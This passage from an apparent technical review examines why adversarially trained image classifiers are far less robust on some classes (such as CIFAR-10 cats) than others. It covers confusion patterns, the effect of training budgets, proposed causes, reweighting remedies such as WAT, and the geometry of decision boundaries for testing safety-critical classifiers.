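| Cats | 41.5% | 25.3% | 16.2 |
| All classes | 65.5% | 52.1% | 13.4 |

They argue that the extra accuracy loss from stronger attacks falls mostly on the vulnerable classes. This table supports the claim only weakly when the loss is measured in percentage points. Replacing FGSM with PGD lowers accuracy by an average of 14.3 points for the four weakest classes and 12.7 for the other six, and frogs lose more points than cats. The pattern is clearer in relative terms, since cats lose 39% of their FGSM accuracy and cars lose 12%.

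A second experiment supports the claim better. Tian and colleagues multiplied a network's scores by a constant before computing the attack's loss, to give PGD a more useful gradient. One network, trained with hypersphere embedding, gave similar probabilities to many classes. Multiplying its scores by 50 reduced its average accuracy under attack from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy on deer fell from 47.9% to 23.0%, while accuracy on horses fell only from 70.5% to 66.9%. A tester who used only ordinary PGD would have overstated average accuracy by about 10 points and accuracy on deer by about 25.

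### How stable the ranking is

Tian and colleagues tested 20 combinations of four training methods and five attacks. Cats scored lowest and cars highest in all of them, but some results were close. In one combination, cats scored 38.5% and birds 39.0% on 200 images each, a difference of one image.

A classifier with respectable average accuracy can still do far worse on its worst class. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, report that a network trained with TRADES correctly classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images under 20 steps of PGD, but only 23% of those in its worst class.

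Benz and colleagues checked whether different network designs find the same classes hard. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy on unmodified images was above or below the average, then computed the cosine similarity between the lists. A value of 1 means two lists have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated. All pairs of designs scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, above 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Two networks for MNIST scored only 0.64, which isn't surprising, because accuracy is close to 100% for nearly every MNIST class and small random differences can change the order of the classes.

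Changing the optimiser, learning rate schedule or weight decay hardly mattered, with similarities above 0.97. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks had similarities above 0.92 with each other. The pattern therefore seems to come mainly from the data.

The weakest class depends on the kind of disturbance. In Benz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, cats were the weakest class under attack, but dogs were weakest under most natural corruptions, including simulated frost and pixelation. Testers therefore can't use an adversarial test to predict which class will be weakest in bad weather.

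Most of these results come from networks trained between 2020 and 2023. The 2026 audit by Shah and colleagues, which used certified scores, again found cats weakest in most CIFAR-10 models, but most of the models it tested date from 2019 to 2021. Recent papers, including *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), still treat the gap between classes as an open problem. A high average accuracy does not rule out such a gap. The current CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy at 8/255, which would be possible with 30% accuracy on cats and about 80% on every other class.

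### Where the flipped labels go

Under attack, classifiers mostly mistake animals for other animals and vehicles for other vehicles. Tian and colleagues perturbed all 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set to attack a TRADES network. The network still labelled 262 correctly. It labelled 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer, 82 as birds, 53 as horses and only 97 as vehicles. Other animals therefore accounted for 87% of the errors.

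The confusion is also roughly symmetric on all six datasets. If many cats are classified as dogs, for example, many dogs are classified as cats. In SVHN, 6s and 8s often flip into each other, presumably because they have similar shapes. Benz and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-100 without any attack. The five classes of people were often confused with each other and almost never with reptiles.

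This is partly good news for safety, because confusing two similar classes often does less harm than confusing two very different ones. But classes that look alike can have very different consequences, as with benign and malignant tumours or speed limit signs with very different numbers. These matrices came from untargeted attacks, so a nearly empty cell isn't evidence that the classifier would resist an attack aimed at causing that specific error.

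### How the gap changes with the test budget

The difference between two classes depends heavily on the budget at which the tester measures it. Suppose a classifier gets every unmodified car and cat right. Accuracy on cars halves with every 8/255 of budget, and accuracy on cats halves with every 4/255:

| Budget | Cars | Cats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 4/255 | 71% | 50% | 21 |
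| 8/255 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 16/255 | 25% | 6% | 19 |
| 32/255 | 6% | 0.4% | 6 |

The two classes' accuracy curves start together, separate and meet again near zero. A tester who measured only at 32/255 might conclude that the classifier treats the classes almost equally, although a typical cat image flips at half the perturbation size that a typical car image does. Comparing the median minimum perturbation of each class, here 4/255 for cats and 8/255 for cars, avoids this problem.

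In published results, the accuracy gap between classes narrows at large budgets. Tian and colleagues' smaller CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 trained at about 8/255, had a standard deviation of 16.9 points between classes at that budget. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu trained the same design with the same budget and tested it with PGD at larger ones. The standard deviation was about 7 points at 16/255 and 4 points at 20/255, where average accuracy was only 5%.

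Adversarially trained networks are already more accurate on some classes than others at a budget of zero, so the left end of the curve is often less tidy than in the example. One of Li and Liu's TRADES networks scored 82.1% on average and 64.6% in its worst class on unmodified images, a gap of 17.5 points. The gap was 26.9 points under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of class accuracy for Ahn's PGD-trained network was larger on unmodified images (21.6 points) than under attack (17.5 points), probably because many classes were so close to zero under attack that they had little accuracy left to lose.

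Plotting one curve per class therefore makes sense. A reported class gap, such as "15 points", should come with the perturbation budget and attack used to measure it, just as an accuracy figure should.

### Whether stronger adversarial training widens the gap

The developer chooses the training budget when building the classifier, but the tester can measure the finished classifier at any test budget.

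Ma and colleagues, in work presented in 2022, trained networks at budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The table shows their results for one design on CIFAR-10, tested with FGSM at 16/255:

| Training budget | Cats | Deer | Horses | Ships | Average of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
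| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

A larger training budget improved the network's average performance but made it worse on cats and deer. Its score rose 28 points on ships and fell four points on cats. Ma and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and fairness, and *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) repeats the finding as established.

Their other results are harder to interpret. Under PGD at 16/255, a ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 averaged 3.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation between classes of about 3 points. Training at 16/255 instead raised these to 22.5% and about 11 points. But a network that gets almost everything wrong can't have large gaps between classes, and the standard deviation divided by the average fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5. The decline in accuracy on cats and deer is better evidence, since a rising average can't explain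 it, but it was measured with FGSM, a weak attack.

Ahn avoids this difficulty in experiments on CIFAR-100 by also reporting accuracy on unmodified images. As the training budget rose from 1/255 to 16/255, the standard deviation of accuracy across classes also rose on these images, with both PGD training and TRADES. Accuracy on chairs stayed close to an ordinary network's at every training budget, while accuracy on foxes fell below 20% with PGD training. Under attack at 8/255, accuracy on foxes stayed below 5% at every training budget.

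So a larger training budget probably widens the absolute gap, at least on these small photographs. Ahn also found that training beyond 8/255 did little to improve average accuracy under attack, and TRADES got worse. A developer who raises the training budget to improve the average should therefore check each class separately, especially those that matter for safety.

### Do similar classes cause the gap?

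Benz and colleagues suggest that a class is weak when another class has very similar features. The symmetric confusion between cats and dogs fits this explanation but shows only a correlation.

Tian and colleagues tested the idea directly by removing every dog from the training set, retraining the network and attacking the cats again. Of 200 cats that the network had previously labelled as dogs under attack, 119 now kept the right label. The other 81 were still misclassified, even though the label "dog" was no longer available.

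This is good evidence that similarity matters, but it also suggests that dogs are only part of the problem. Those 119 cats are about 12% of the 1,000 cats in the test set, while cats scored 27 points below average in the larger network described above. If the two networks are comparable, removing dogs would close less than half of the gap.

The similarity between cats and dogs can't explain why cats do worse than dogs, because it is mutual. Cats may do worse because they closely resemble more classes. In the attack on 1,000 cats, the number misclassified as frogs and deer combined was almost exactly the same as the number misclassified as dogs.

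### Spread and difficulty

A class whose members vary a lot may also be harder to defend. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) studied this with a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes. A version with one input value shows how adversarial training can sacrifice one class.

Suppose class A has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classes are equally common, and the classifier labels everything below a threshold as A. A threshold of −0.34 gives the fewest errors on unmodified inputs.

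An attacker who can move each input by up to 1 can shift each class one unit towards the other, so the means are effectively −1 and +1. The best threshold for attacked inputs is then +0.24. Class A's inputs lie close together and class B's are widely scattered, so moving the threshold to the right corrects more errors on A than it adds on B.

| Threshold and test | Class A (compact) | Class B (spread out) | Average |
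|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unmodified inputs | 95.2% | 87.9% | 91.5% |
| Adversarial training, unmodified inputs | 98.7% | 81.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary training, attacked inputs | 74.5% | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| Adversarial training, attacked inputs | 89.2% | 64.8% | 77.0% |

Adversarial training raises average accuracy under attack by 2.3 points but lowers class B's accuracy by ten. The training worked as intended, since its goal is to maximise the average. Ma and colleagues proved that, in this kind of model, a larger training budget widens the gap. Intuitively, attacks push the classes closer together, so the more compact class has more influence on where the threshold goes.

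The argument shows that unequal spread alone can produce the pattern. It doesn't show that unequal spread causes the pattern in photographs, because real classes aren't Gaussian and a deep network's boundary isn't a single threshold.

Ahn offers some evidence about the difficulty of different classes. In CIFAR-100 networks, accuracy on training images of chairs rose steadily during both ordinary and adversarial training, while accuracy on foxes fluctuated. One network, adversarially trained at 1/255, correctly classified over 80% of attacked foxes in the training images but none in the test images. It had apparently memorised the training foxes without learning anything that would help it resist attacks on new ones.

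Ahn concludes that stable training on unmodified images predicts robustness. This would be useful to developers, since an ordinary network takes little compute to train. But the result doesn't separate the effect of a class's spread from that of its similarity to neighbouring classes, because either would make the class difficult to learn.

*DAFA* (2024) measures each class's spread separately from its distance to other classes. It takes the values in a trained network's second-to-last layer, finds the centre of each class, and calculates both the average squared distance from images to their own centre and the distances between centres. A class can have a low spread and still be weak because another class's centre is nearby. Because the measurements describe what the network has learned, they can't show on their own whether the data or the training produced the spread.

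Benz and colleagues also examined whether the gap between classes comes from features that are useful but easy to change, which some researchers blame for adversarial examples in general. They trained one network on data containing mainly such features and another on data containing mainly robust ones. Both networks showed the gap, so the type of feature probably isn't its main cause.

### Backgrounds

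Tian and colleagues added two sets of background colours to the handwritten digits. Digits with similar backgrounds, such as 2 and 3, flipped into each other under attack, while digits with different backgrounds rarely did. The colours had almost no effect on accuracy under ordinary training, so a background can determine which labels an attack produces even when accuracy on unmodified images barely changes.

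The experiment used a very large budget, 0.5, so it shows which labels PGD tended to reach, not which ones were impossible to reach.

They then replaced the backgrounds of all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test cats with white, without retraining the network. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%. Without the attack, it rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The number of cats that became dogs fell from 254 to 136, while the number that became aeroplanes rose from 34 to 76.

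So backgrounds contribute to the low accuracy on cats. But Tian and colleagues changed only the cat images, so the result doesn't show that backgrounds explain the difference in accuracy between cats and other classes. White backgrounds might have helped dogs and birds just as much. For a medical or road-sign classifier, a tester could repeat the experiment on every class by cutting out the lesion or sign and placing it on the same set of backgrounds.

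### Unequal data

Classifiers usually do worse on classes with few training examples. Class imbalance can't explain the CIFAR-10 results, because every class has the same number of images. It may still add to the gap between classes in real applications, where dangerous cases are often rare.

Adversarial training can amplify an existing imbalance between classes. In the Gaussian example, suppose both classes have a standard deviation of 1, the means are −2 and +2, and A is four times as common as B. The threshold that minimizes error on unmodified inputs is then 0.35 on B's side of the midpoint. With an attack budget of 1, the best threshold is 0.69 on B's side. This shift raises class B's error rate on unmodified inputs from 4.9% to 9.6%, although the two classes have the same spread.

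Of the four proposed causes, similarity and background have the best evidence for photographs, because researchers changed them and measured the effect. Spread is supported mostly by theory and correlations. Unequal data does not contribute to CIFAR-10's gap, but it is easy to check for in other datasets by counting the training examples in each class.

### Reweighting the classes

The simplest remedy is to give errors on weak classes more weight during training. Benz and colleagues started every class with a weight of 1. After each pass through the training data, they added 0.05 to the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and subtracted 0.05 from the others.

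On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on attacked cat images by about 7 points, and the worst class went from over 30 points below average to about 15 below. But average accuracy under attack fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so part of the narrower gap came from lower accuracy on other classes.

A developer who cares about one class can fix its weight in advance. Benz and colleagues tried this for cats in an ordinary network, with these results on unmodified images:

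| Weight on cats | Accuracy on cats | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 92.9% |
| 10 | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 50 | 93.1% | 80.2% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 60.9% |

A weight of 20 barely improved accuracy on cats and lowered average accuracy by almost four points. At a weight of 100, the network recognized nearly every cat but misclassified 39% of all images. This tradeoff might be acceptable for a screening test in which a doctor checks every alarm, but probably not for a car that brakes whenever its classifier labels something a pedestrian.

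*To be Robust or to be Fair* combines reweighting with remargining, which gives the weak classes larger perturbation budgets in training. In one of its experiments, PGD training had a robust error (one minus accuracy under attack) of 46.7% on average and 71.2% in the worst class. Reweighting alone reduced the worst-class error only to 70.7%, while both methods together reduced it to 63.1%, with almost no change in the average. However, the best ordinary method, a version of TRADES, had an average error of 42.7%, about four points lower than the combination.

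### Training for the worst class

Li and Liu's method, WAT (worst-class adversarial training), adjusts the weights according to each class's whole history:

1. After each pass through the training data, measure the loss of every class on separate validation images.
2. Add it to that class's running total.
3. Make the class's new weight proportional to exp(η × total), where η controls how strongly the weights react.

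With η = 0.1, a class with a total loss of 20 gets 1.65 times the weight of a class with a total loss of 15. The method also treats the average over all classes as an extra class, so that the average still affects training.

Li and Liu compared the remedies on CIFAR-10, using the same network design and AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training method | Average, unmodified | Average, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
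|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.1% | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| Reweighting | 81.8% | 46.1% | 25.4% |
| Reweighting and remargining | 80.7% | 45.9% | 26.1% |
| Benz and colleagues' weighting | 76.3% | 40.3% | 29.2% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 46.0% | 30.1% |

WAT raised worst-class accuracy by 8.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points, while Benz and colleagues' weighting raised worst-class accuracy by 7.5 points and lowered the average by 8.3. The worst-class difference between the two methods is nine images in 1,000 and could be chance, but WAT's smaller loss in average accuracy is clear. On a larger network, WAT raised worst-class accuracy from 20.9% to 30.7% and lowered the average from 51.2% to 49.1%.

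Even so, at the best worst-class accuracy in the table, the model misclassifies about 70% of the images in that class under attack, including those it already got wrong without an attack. Increasing η to 0.5 raised worst-class accuracy by only one more point, to 31.1%, and reduced average accuracy to 44.0%.

These gains may also depend on having few classes and plenty of data. In Ahn's CIFAR-100 tests, adding reweighting and remargining to TRADES raised the worst class's accuracy under attack from 0% to 1%, a single image, and lowered the average from 19.6% to 15.9%.

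### Penalising the confusion matrix

Jin and colleagues add a penalty based on the confusion matrix under attack, with its diagonal set to zero. Their method penalises the matrix's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which multiplying by the matrix can lengthen a vector. For K classes,

worst-class error ≤ √K × spectral norm,

so reducing the norm lowers a ceiling on the worst-class error.

For the invented road signs in the previous section, the spectral norm at 4/255 is about 0.41. The ceiling on worst-class error is √3 × 0.41, or about 72%, while the actual worst-class error is 55%. The ceiling loosens as the number of classes, K, grows, because it includes the factor √K. A lower norm therefore doesn't guarantee that the worst class has improved, so the tester still has to measure that class's error.

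Unlike class weights, the penalty uses every cell of the matrix, so it reflects which wrong labels the errors produce. But it doesn't account for how dangerous each error is. Swapping the labels "yield" and "speed limit" throughout the matrix would leave the norm unchanged, even if mistaking a stop sign for one is much more dangerous than mistaking it for the other.

Sun and colleagues vary the strength of the training attack from class to class. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* trains for the worst-case mix of classes, and Ma and colleagues add a penalty on the variance between classes.

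Any of these remedies can move errors from one class to another. Tian and colleagues lowered the weight of the robustness term for dogs in TRADES from 6 to 0.5, which raised accuracy on attacked cats from 26.2% to 33.6% but cut accuracy on attacked dogs from 43.0% to 34.1%. Such a change might be worth making if it improved accuracy on "malignant" and worsened it on "benign", but with "pedestrian" and "cyclist" it would protect one group of people at the expense of another. After applying a remedy, the tester should therefore rebuild the whole confusion matrix and repeat the targeted attacks on the dangerous pairs.

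## What the results show about decision boundaries

A decision boundary is *fragile* at a budget ε if perturbations within that budget can move many correctly classified inputs across it. Fragility depends on the data as well as the classifier, because a boundary in a region of input space where no road sign appears causes no flips.

The share of inputs within ε of a decision boundary is at least A(0) − A(ε), the drop in the budget curve. The confusion matrix shows how many of the flips occurred between each pair of classes. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where their scores are equal (zᵢ − zⱼ = 0). Crossing this boundary changes the label only where both classes score higher than all the others.

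The wrong label doesn't always identify the nearest boundary. An attack at the full budget may push a stop sign through a narrow "yield" region and into "speed limit", and the matrix records only "speed limit". The tester can find the first boundary along the path by moving from the original image to the attacked one in small steps and noting the first new label.

### A threshold between two classes

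Suppose the inputs are single numbers. One class has a mean of −1 and the other a mean of +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier's decision boundary is a single threshold. The table shows what an attacker can achieve by shifting each input by up to 0.5, with the threshold at 0 and at −0.3.

| Threshold | Class mean | Wrong before the attack | Flipped by the attack | Wrong under attack |
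|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| 0 | +1 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| −0.3 | −1 | 8.1% | 26.4% | 34.5% |
| −0.3 | +1 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 5.5% |

With the threshold at 0, the classifier mislabels an input from the upper class if its value before perturbation is below 0.5. That cutoff is one standard deviation below the class mean, so 15.9% of inputs from the class are mislabeled. The lower class has the same error rate. Moving the threshold to −0.3 brings it closer to the lower class, so the classifier mislabels more inputs from that class than from the upper one.

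The average error under attack rises only from 15.9% to 20.0%, which doesn't reflect most of the change. A threshold at +0.3 would give exactly the same average curve as one at −0.3, with the error rates of the two classes swapped. If the lower class is "malignant" and the upper class "benign", an attacker can hide 34.5% of malignant tumours when the threshold is at −0.3 but only 5.5% when it is at +0.3, a difference that is visible in the matrix but not in the average curve.

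An attack can cause more errors in one class than the other either because the boundary is off-centre or because the classes differ in spread. If the threshold stays at 0 but the upper class has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the classifier mislabels 30.9% of the upper class under attack, compared with 15.9% of the lower class. The median minimum perturbation of each class distinguishes the two explanations. It is 1.0 for both classes when only the spread differs, but 0.7 for the lower class and 1.3 for the upper class when the threshold is at −0.3.

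### Estimating the distance from gradients

For a small perturbation δ, the gap between two scores changes by about g·δ, where g = ∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ. The most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the gap is the *dual norm* of g. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this is the sum of the absolute entries of g, and for ℓ2 perturbations it is the ordinary length of g. The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is therefore

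(zᵢ − zⱼ) / (dual norm of ∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ).

Göpfert and colleagues show that this is exact for a linear classifier. For a deep network it is an estimate, which DeepFool recomputes at every step.

Suppose a classifier scores "stop" 0.6 above "yield" and 1.5 above "speed limit" on an image of a stop sign, and the absolute entries of the corresponding gradient differences add up to 50 and 150. The estimated ℓ∞ distances to the decision boundaries are 0.6/50 = 0.012 (3.1/255) for "yield" and 1.5/150 = 0.010 (2.6/255) for "speed limit". The "speed limit" boundary is closer, even though "yield" has the higher score of the two.

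The tester can then compare each estimate with the smallest perturbation at which a targeted attack flips the label. If the estimate is 3.1/255 but the attack reaches "yield" at 2/255, the gap must close faster than the gradient at the original image predicts. This is certain because the attack found an actual flip. If the smallest flip found is at 5/255, the boundary may bend away from the image, or the attack may have missed a closer crossing. More restarts or a certificate can help determine which.

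If the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary differs from the true distance, the score gap is not linear, but the boundary could still be flat. For example, if the gap is the cube of a linear score, it is zero exactly where the linear score is zero, so the boundary is flat. The first-order estimate is still only a third of the true distance.

Measuring the distance to the boundary in more than one direction shows how the boundary curves. Suppose the nearest crossing is at ℓ2 distance d. The tester picks a direction at right angles to the direction of that crossing and searches along the diagonal halfway between the two. A flat boundary would cross this diagonal at about 1.41d. A crossing at 1.1d means that the boundary curves towards the input, and one at 2d means that it curves away.

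Paiton and colleagues calculated curvature directly for 50 CIFAR-10 images. This requires second derivatives, so they used networks with a smooth activation function. At every point they examined, the boundary curved towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter. Boundaries curved more along the directions that attacks found than along random ones, so a tester who probed only random directions would underestimate the curvature.

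### One attack finds one direction

The smallest perturbation an attack finds that flips the classifier's decision gives a single point on the decision boundary. To learn more about the boundary's shape, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest flip, then for the nearest flip at right angles to the first, and so on, until they had 50 directions for each of 100 images. The table shows accuracy when the attacker can perturb an image only along the first, second or tenth of these directions.

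| Network | ℓ2 budget | First direction | Second direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 51.4% | 62.9% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.50 | 65.4% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 1.00 | 36.3% | 54.5% | 73.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.00 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 17.3% |

At a budget of 0.25, even the tenth direction changes the classification of nearly all the images that the ordinary network got right. A defence that blocked only the direction found by one attack would therefore achieve very little. Along the first direction, accuracy falls to 50% at a budget of about 0.1 for the ordinary network and, by interpolation, about 0.77 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training moved the boundary roughly seven times further away in this comparison.

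The boundary also tends to stay close between these directions. Paiton and colleagues sampled random mixtures of them and found that the distance to the boundary usually grew smoothly and slowly as they added more directions. But they counted only crossings at valid pixel values, which left out up to 60% of the sampled mixtures for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary may be further away in those mixtures.

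Searching in several directions from an image also reveals more neighbouring classes. After adversarial training, the wrong labels near an image were more varied for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all except birds and ships. A confusion matrix that records only the nearest label change omits many of these neighbours, which is another reason to run targeted attacks on pairs of classes that are dangerous to confuse.

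### Why boundaries lie so close to the data

Researchers still disagree about why small perturbations work. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that misclassified inputs form rare pockets scattered densely among correctly classified ones, as rational numbers are among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this doesn't explain how training would create such pockets. Paiton and colleagues found flips over wide, connected ranges of directions, which also counts against isolated pockets.

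Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes add up because networks are nearly linear (see the background section). This fits the fact that a single gradient step often flips a deep network's label. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score for the unperturbed image also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect of a perturbation need not grow. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28×28 and 200×200 pixels. Both had a 2.7% error rate. Making the classifiers mislabel 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both.

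The experiment with enlarged pictures shows that extra pixels alone don't make a classifier more fragile. But enlarging a picture adds hardly any new information, so the experiment doesn't test classifiers that become accurate by adding up many weak, separate signals. The linear explanation is most convincing for those classifiers.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image has 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so the attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would also find that image ambiguous. A linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions therefore does not necessarily have a boundary close to the data.

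Fawzi and colleagues blame classifiers that are too simple for a difficult task. For a linear classifier with no constant term and two equally common classes, they prove that

average distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂ + 2MR,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means, M is the greatest length of any input and R is the error rate. If the means are close together, no accurate linear classifier can be robust, however the developer trains it.

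Their example uses images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The images with vertical lines are also slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by adding up the brightness, so a small change in brightness flips the label. For 2×2 images with a brightness shift of 0.05 per pixel, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.1. A quadratic classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can recognise the line's orientation instead. It is also perfectly accurate, and the distance to its boundary is 0.71.

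Experiments on real digits support the same conclusion. In the test on 4s and 5s described in the background section, the linear classifier had an error rate of 7.0% and an average distance of 0.08. A cubic classifier had an error rate of 0.6% and an average distance of 0.24, and the most flexible classifier had 0.5% and 0.32.

The theorem explains less than these experiments suggest. With images of length 1 and an error rate of 7%, the term 2MR alone is 0.14, so the bound permits a distance larger than the measured 0.08. Lack of flexibility is also a poor explanation for why deep networks' boundaries lie so close to their inputs. Paiton and colleagues compared networks of identical design and found that adversarial training alone moved the boundary much further away. The design could evidently support a more distant boundary, but ordinary training didn't produce one.

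Tanay and Griffin propose *boundary tilting* instead. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction with little variation barely affects accuracy but can bring it very close to the data.

Suppose each input has two values, x₁ and x₂. The mean of x₁ is −1 or +1, depending on the class, and its standard deviation is 0.3. The mean of x₂ is 0 in both classes, and its standard deviation is 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ is 99.96% accurate, and a typical input is 1.0 from its boundary. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ is 99.92% accurate, but a typical input is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from its boundary. An attacker can reach this second boundary mainly by changing x₂ by about 0.1, which is ten times its standard deviation.

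In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (a weak penalty on complicated solutions) led to tilted boundaries and strong adversarial examples. Strong regularisation gave a boundary close to the one midway between the class means. Their mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, and tilting along rarely used directions can't explain adversarial examples that stay within the data's natural variation. According to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Stutz, Hein and Schiele found such examples in 2019.

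Another explanation, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, is that networks learn features that do predict the label but that people can't see and attackers can easily change. The faint brightness difference in the line images is one such feature. Salvatore and colleagues accept that this idea has good empirical support but don't think it explains everything. If it did, robust networks would only need to ignore certain features, but the team's measurements show that the entire region of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class changes shape.

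A tester can partly distinguish tilting from reliance on brittle features. In the tilting example, x₂ doesn't predict the class on unmodified data, whereas a brittle feature does. The tester can take the directions that flip many "stop" signs to "yield" and measure how far unmodified signs of each type lie along them. If the two types differ consistently on held-out images, the attack is changing a predictive feature; if not, tilting is more plausible. Both can occur in the same network, and near-linearity could also help many small changes add up in either case.

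### Does geometry predict robustness?

Salvatore and colleagues tested whether fragile networks have unusually large class regions. For each class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave that class a probability above 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled, using the *participation ratio*,

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances along the images' main directions of variation. If the variation is spread evenly over three directions, the ratio is 3.

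CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, but real images of one class have a participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of about 10. The ratio for an ordinary network's confident region was about 3,060. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Regions with fewer dimensions were further from both random starting points and real images.

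This is a correlation between networks, and adversarial training may cause both the smaller regions and the greater robustness. Salvatore and colleagues' simplified model also leaves much of the fragility unexplained. It treats a class region as a randomly placed ellipsoid. Even when the ellipsoid fills every dimension, its squared distance from a random point is about 50, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, while an ordinary network in Paiton and colleagues' tests lost nearly half its accuracy at 0.1. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks with masked gradients, so a low dimension isn't yet evidence that a new defence works.

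Results from Ismalej and colleagues seem to contradict the idea that geometry predicts robustness. They trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits and measured how far attacks moved each image in the network's internal representation. When each network was tested against the attack used in its training, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy but had the least stable representations.

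The disagreement comes largely from the attacks, because the ℓ∞ attack in that study was much weaker than FGSM at the same nominal budget. When every network faced FGSM at the largest budget, the two rankings agreed:

| Training | Accuracy lost | Relative movement of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

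The study used only one-step attacks. How far an image's representation moves inside a network also isn't the same as its distance to a decision boundary, since it can move far without crossing one or cross one after a tiny movement. Measuring this movement may help explain a test result, but it can't replace running the attack.

### Mistakes in reading geometry from flips

Very different boundaries can produce the same budget curve. Suppose one classifier has a flat boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from every input, and another has a spherical boundary of radius 1 around every input. Under a perfect attack, both curves stay at 100% up to a budget of 1 and then drop to zero. But random noise of length 1.5 in 3,072 dimensions almost never crosses the flat boundary and always crosses the spherical one. Testing with random noise, including noise much larger than the smallest perturbation that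 changes the classification, distinguishes the two cases, as does searching in several perpendicular directions.

Measuring the distance to the decision boundary in a second norm can also show that a two-class classifier isn't linear. If it were linear, the measured ratio of ℓ2 to ℓ∞ distance would be the same for every input once the attacks had converged.

A classifier's confidence is a poor measure of how far an input is from the decision boundary. Salvatore and colleagues report that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are often at least 95% confident in their correct labels, whereas robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident. Judging distance by confidence would therefore rank the less robust networks first. The first-order estimate of distance is better because rescaling the scores doesn't change it. The smallest perturbation that a strong attack finds to change the label is a better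 measure than either.

Even a smooth, gradual curve can be misleading. Suppose every input lies 1/255 from a boundary, but masked gradients make the attack succeed on only 20% of inputs at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 80% at 8/255. The measured curve falls steadily, as if the inputs lay at many different distances, but the true curve drops to zero at 1/255. Besides the earlier checks for masking, the tester can compare the distances at which a gradient-free attack flips inputs with the first-order estimates. If the flips occur at a small fraction of the estimated distance, the gradients are probably misleading. If the attack flips no inputs, only a certificate can settle the doubt.

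At extremely small distances, the boundary isn't fixed. Shanmugavelu and colleagues placed inputs on the boundary of a linear classifier with 1,000 input values and changed only the order in which the computer added the numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, the score varied by up to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction, enough to change the label. They could push inputs in this narrow band around the boundary towards a chosen label at least 82.7% of the time by running other work on the same graphics processor. Lower precision widens the band. If a minimum-norm attack leaves an input inside it, the tester can move the input slightly further past the boundary.

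## Judging a classifier for a safety-critical use

To decide whether a classifier is safe enough to use, evaluators need a maximum acceptable rate for each dangerous error and a measured rate to compare with it. Knowing where the classifier fails is not enough. Published tests of road-sign, medical and security classifiers rarely include both rates, because most of them report average accuracy.

### Budget sweeps on road signs

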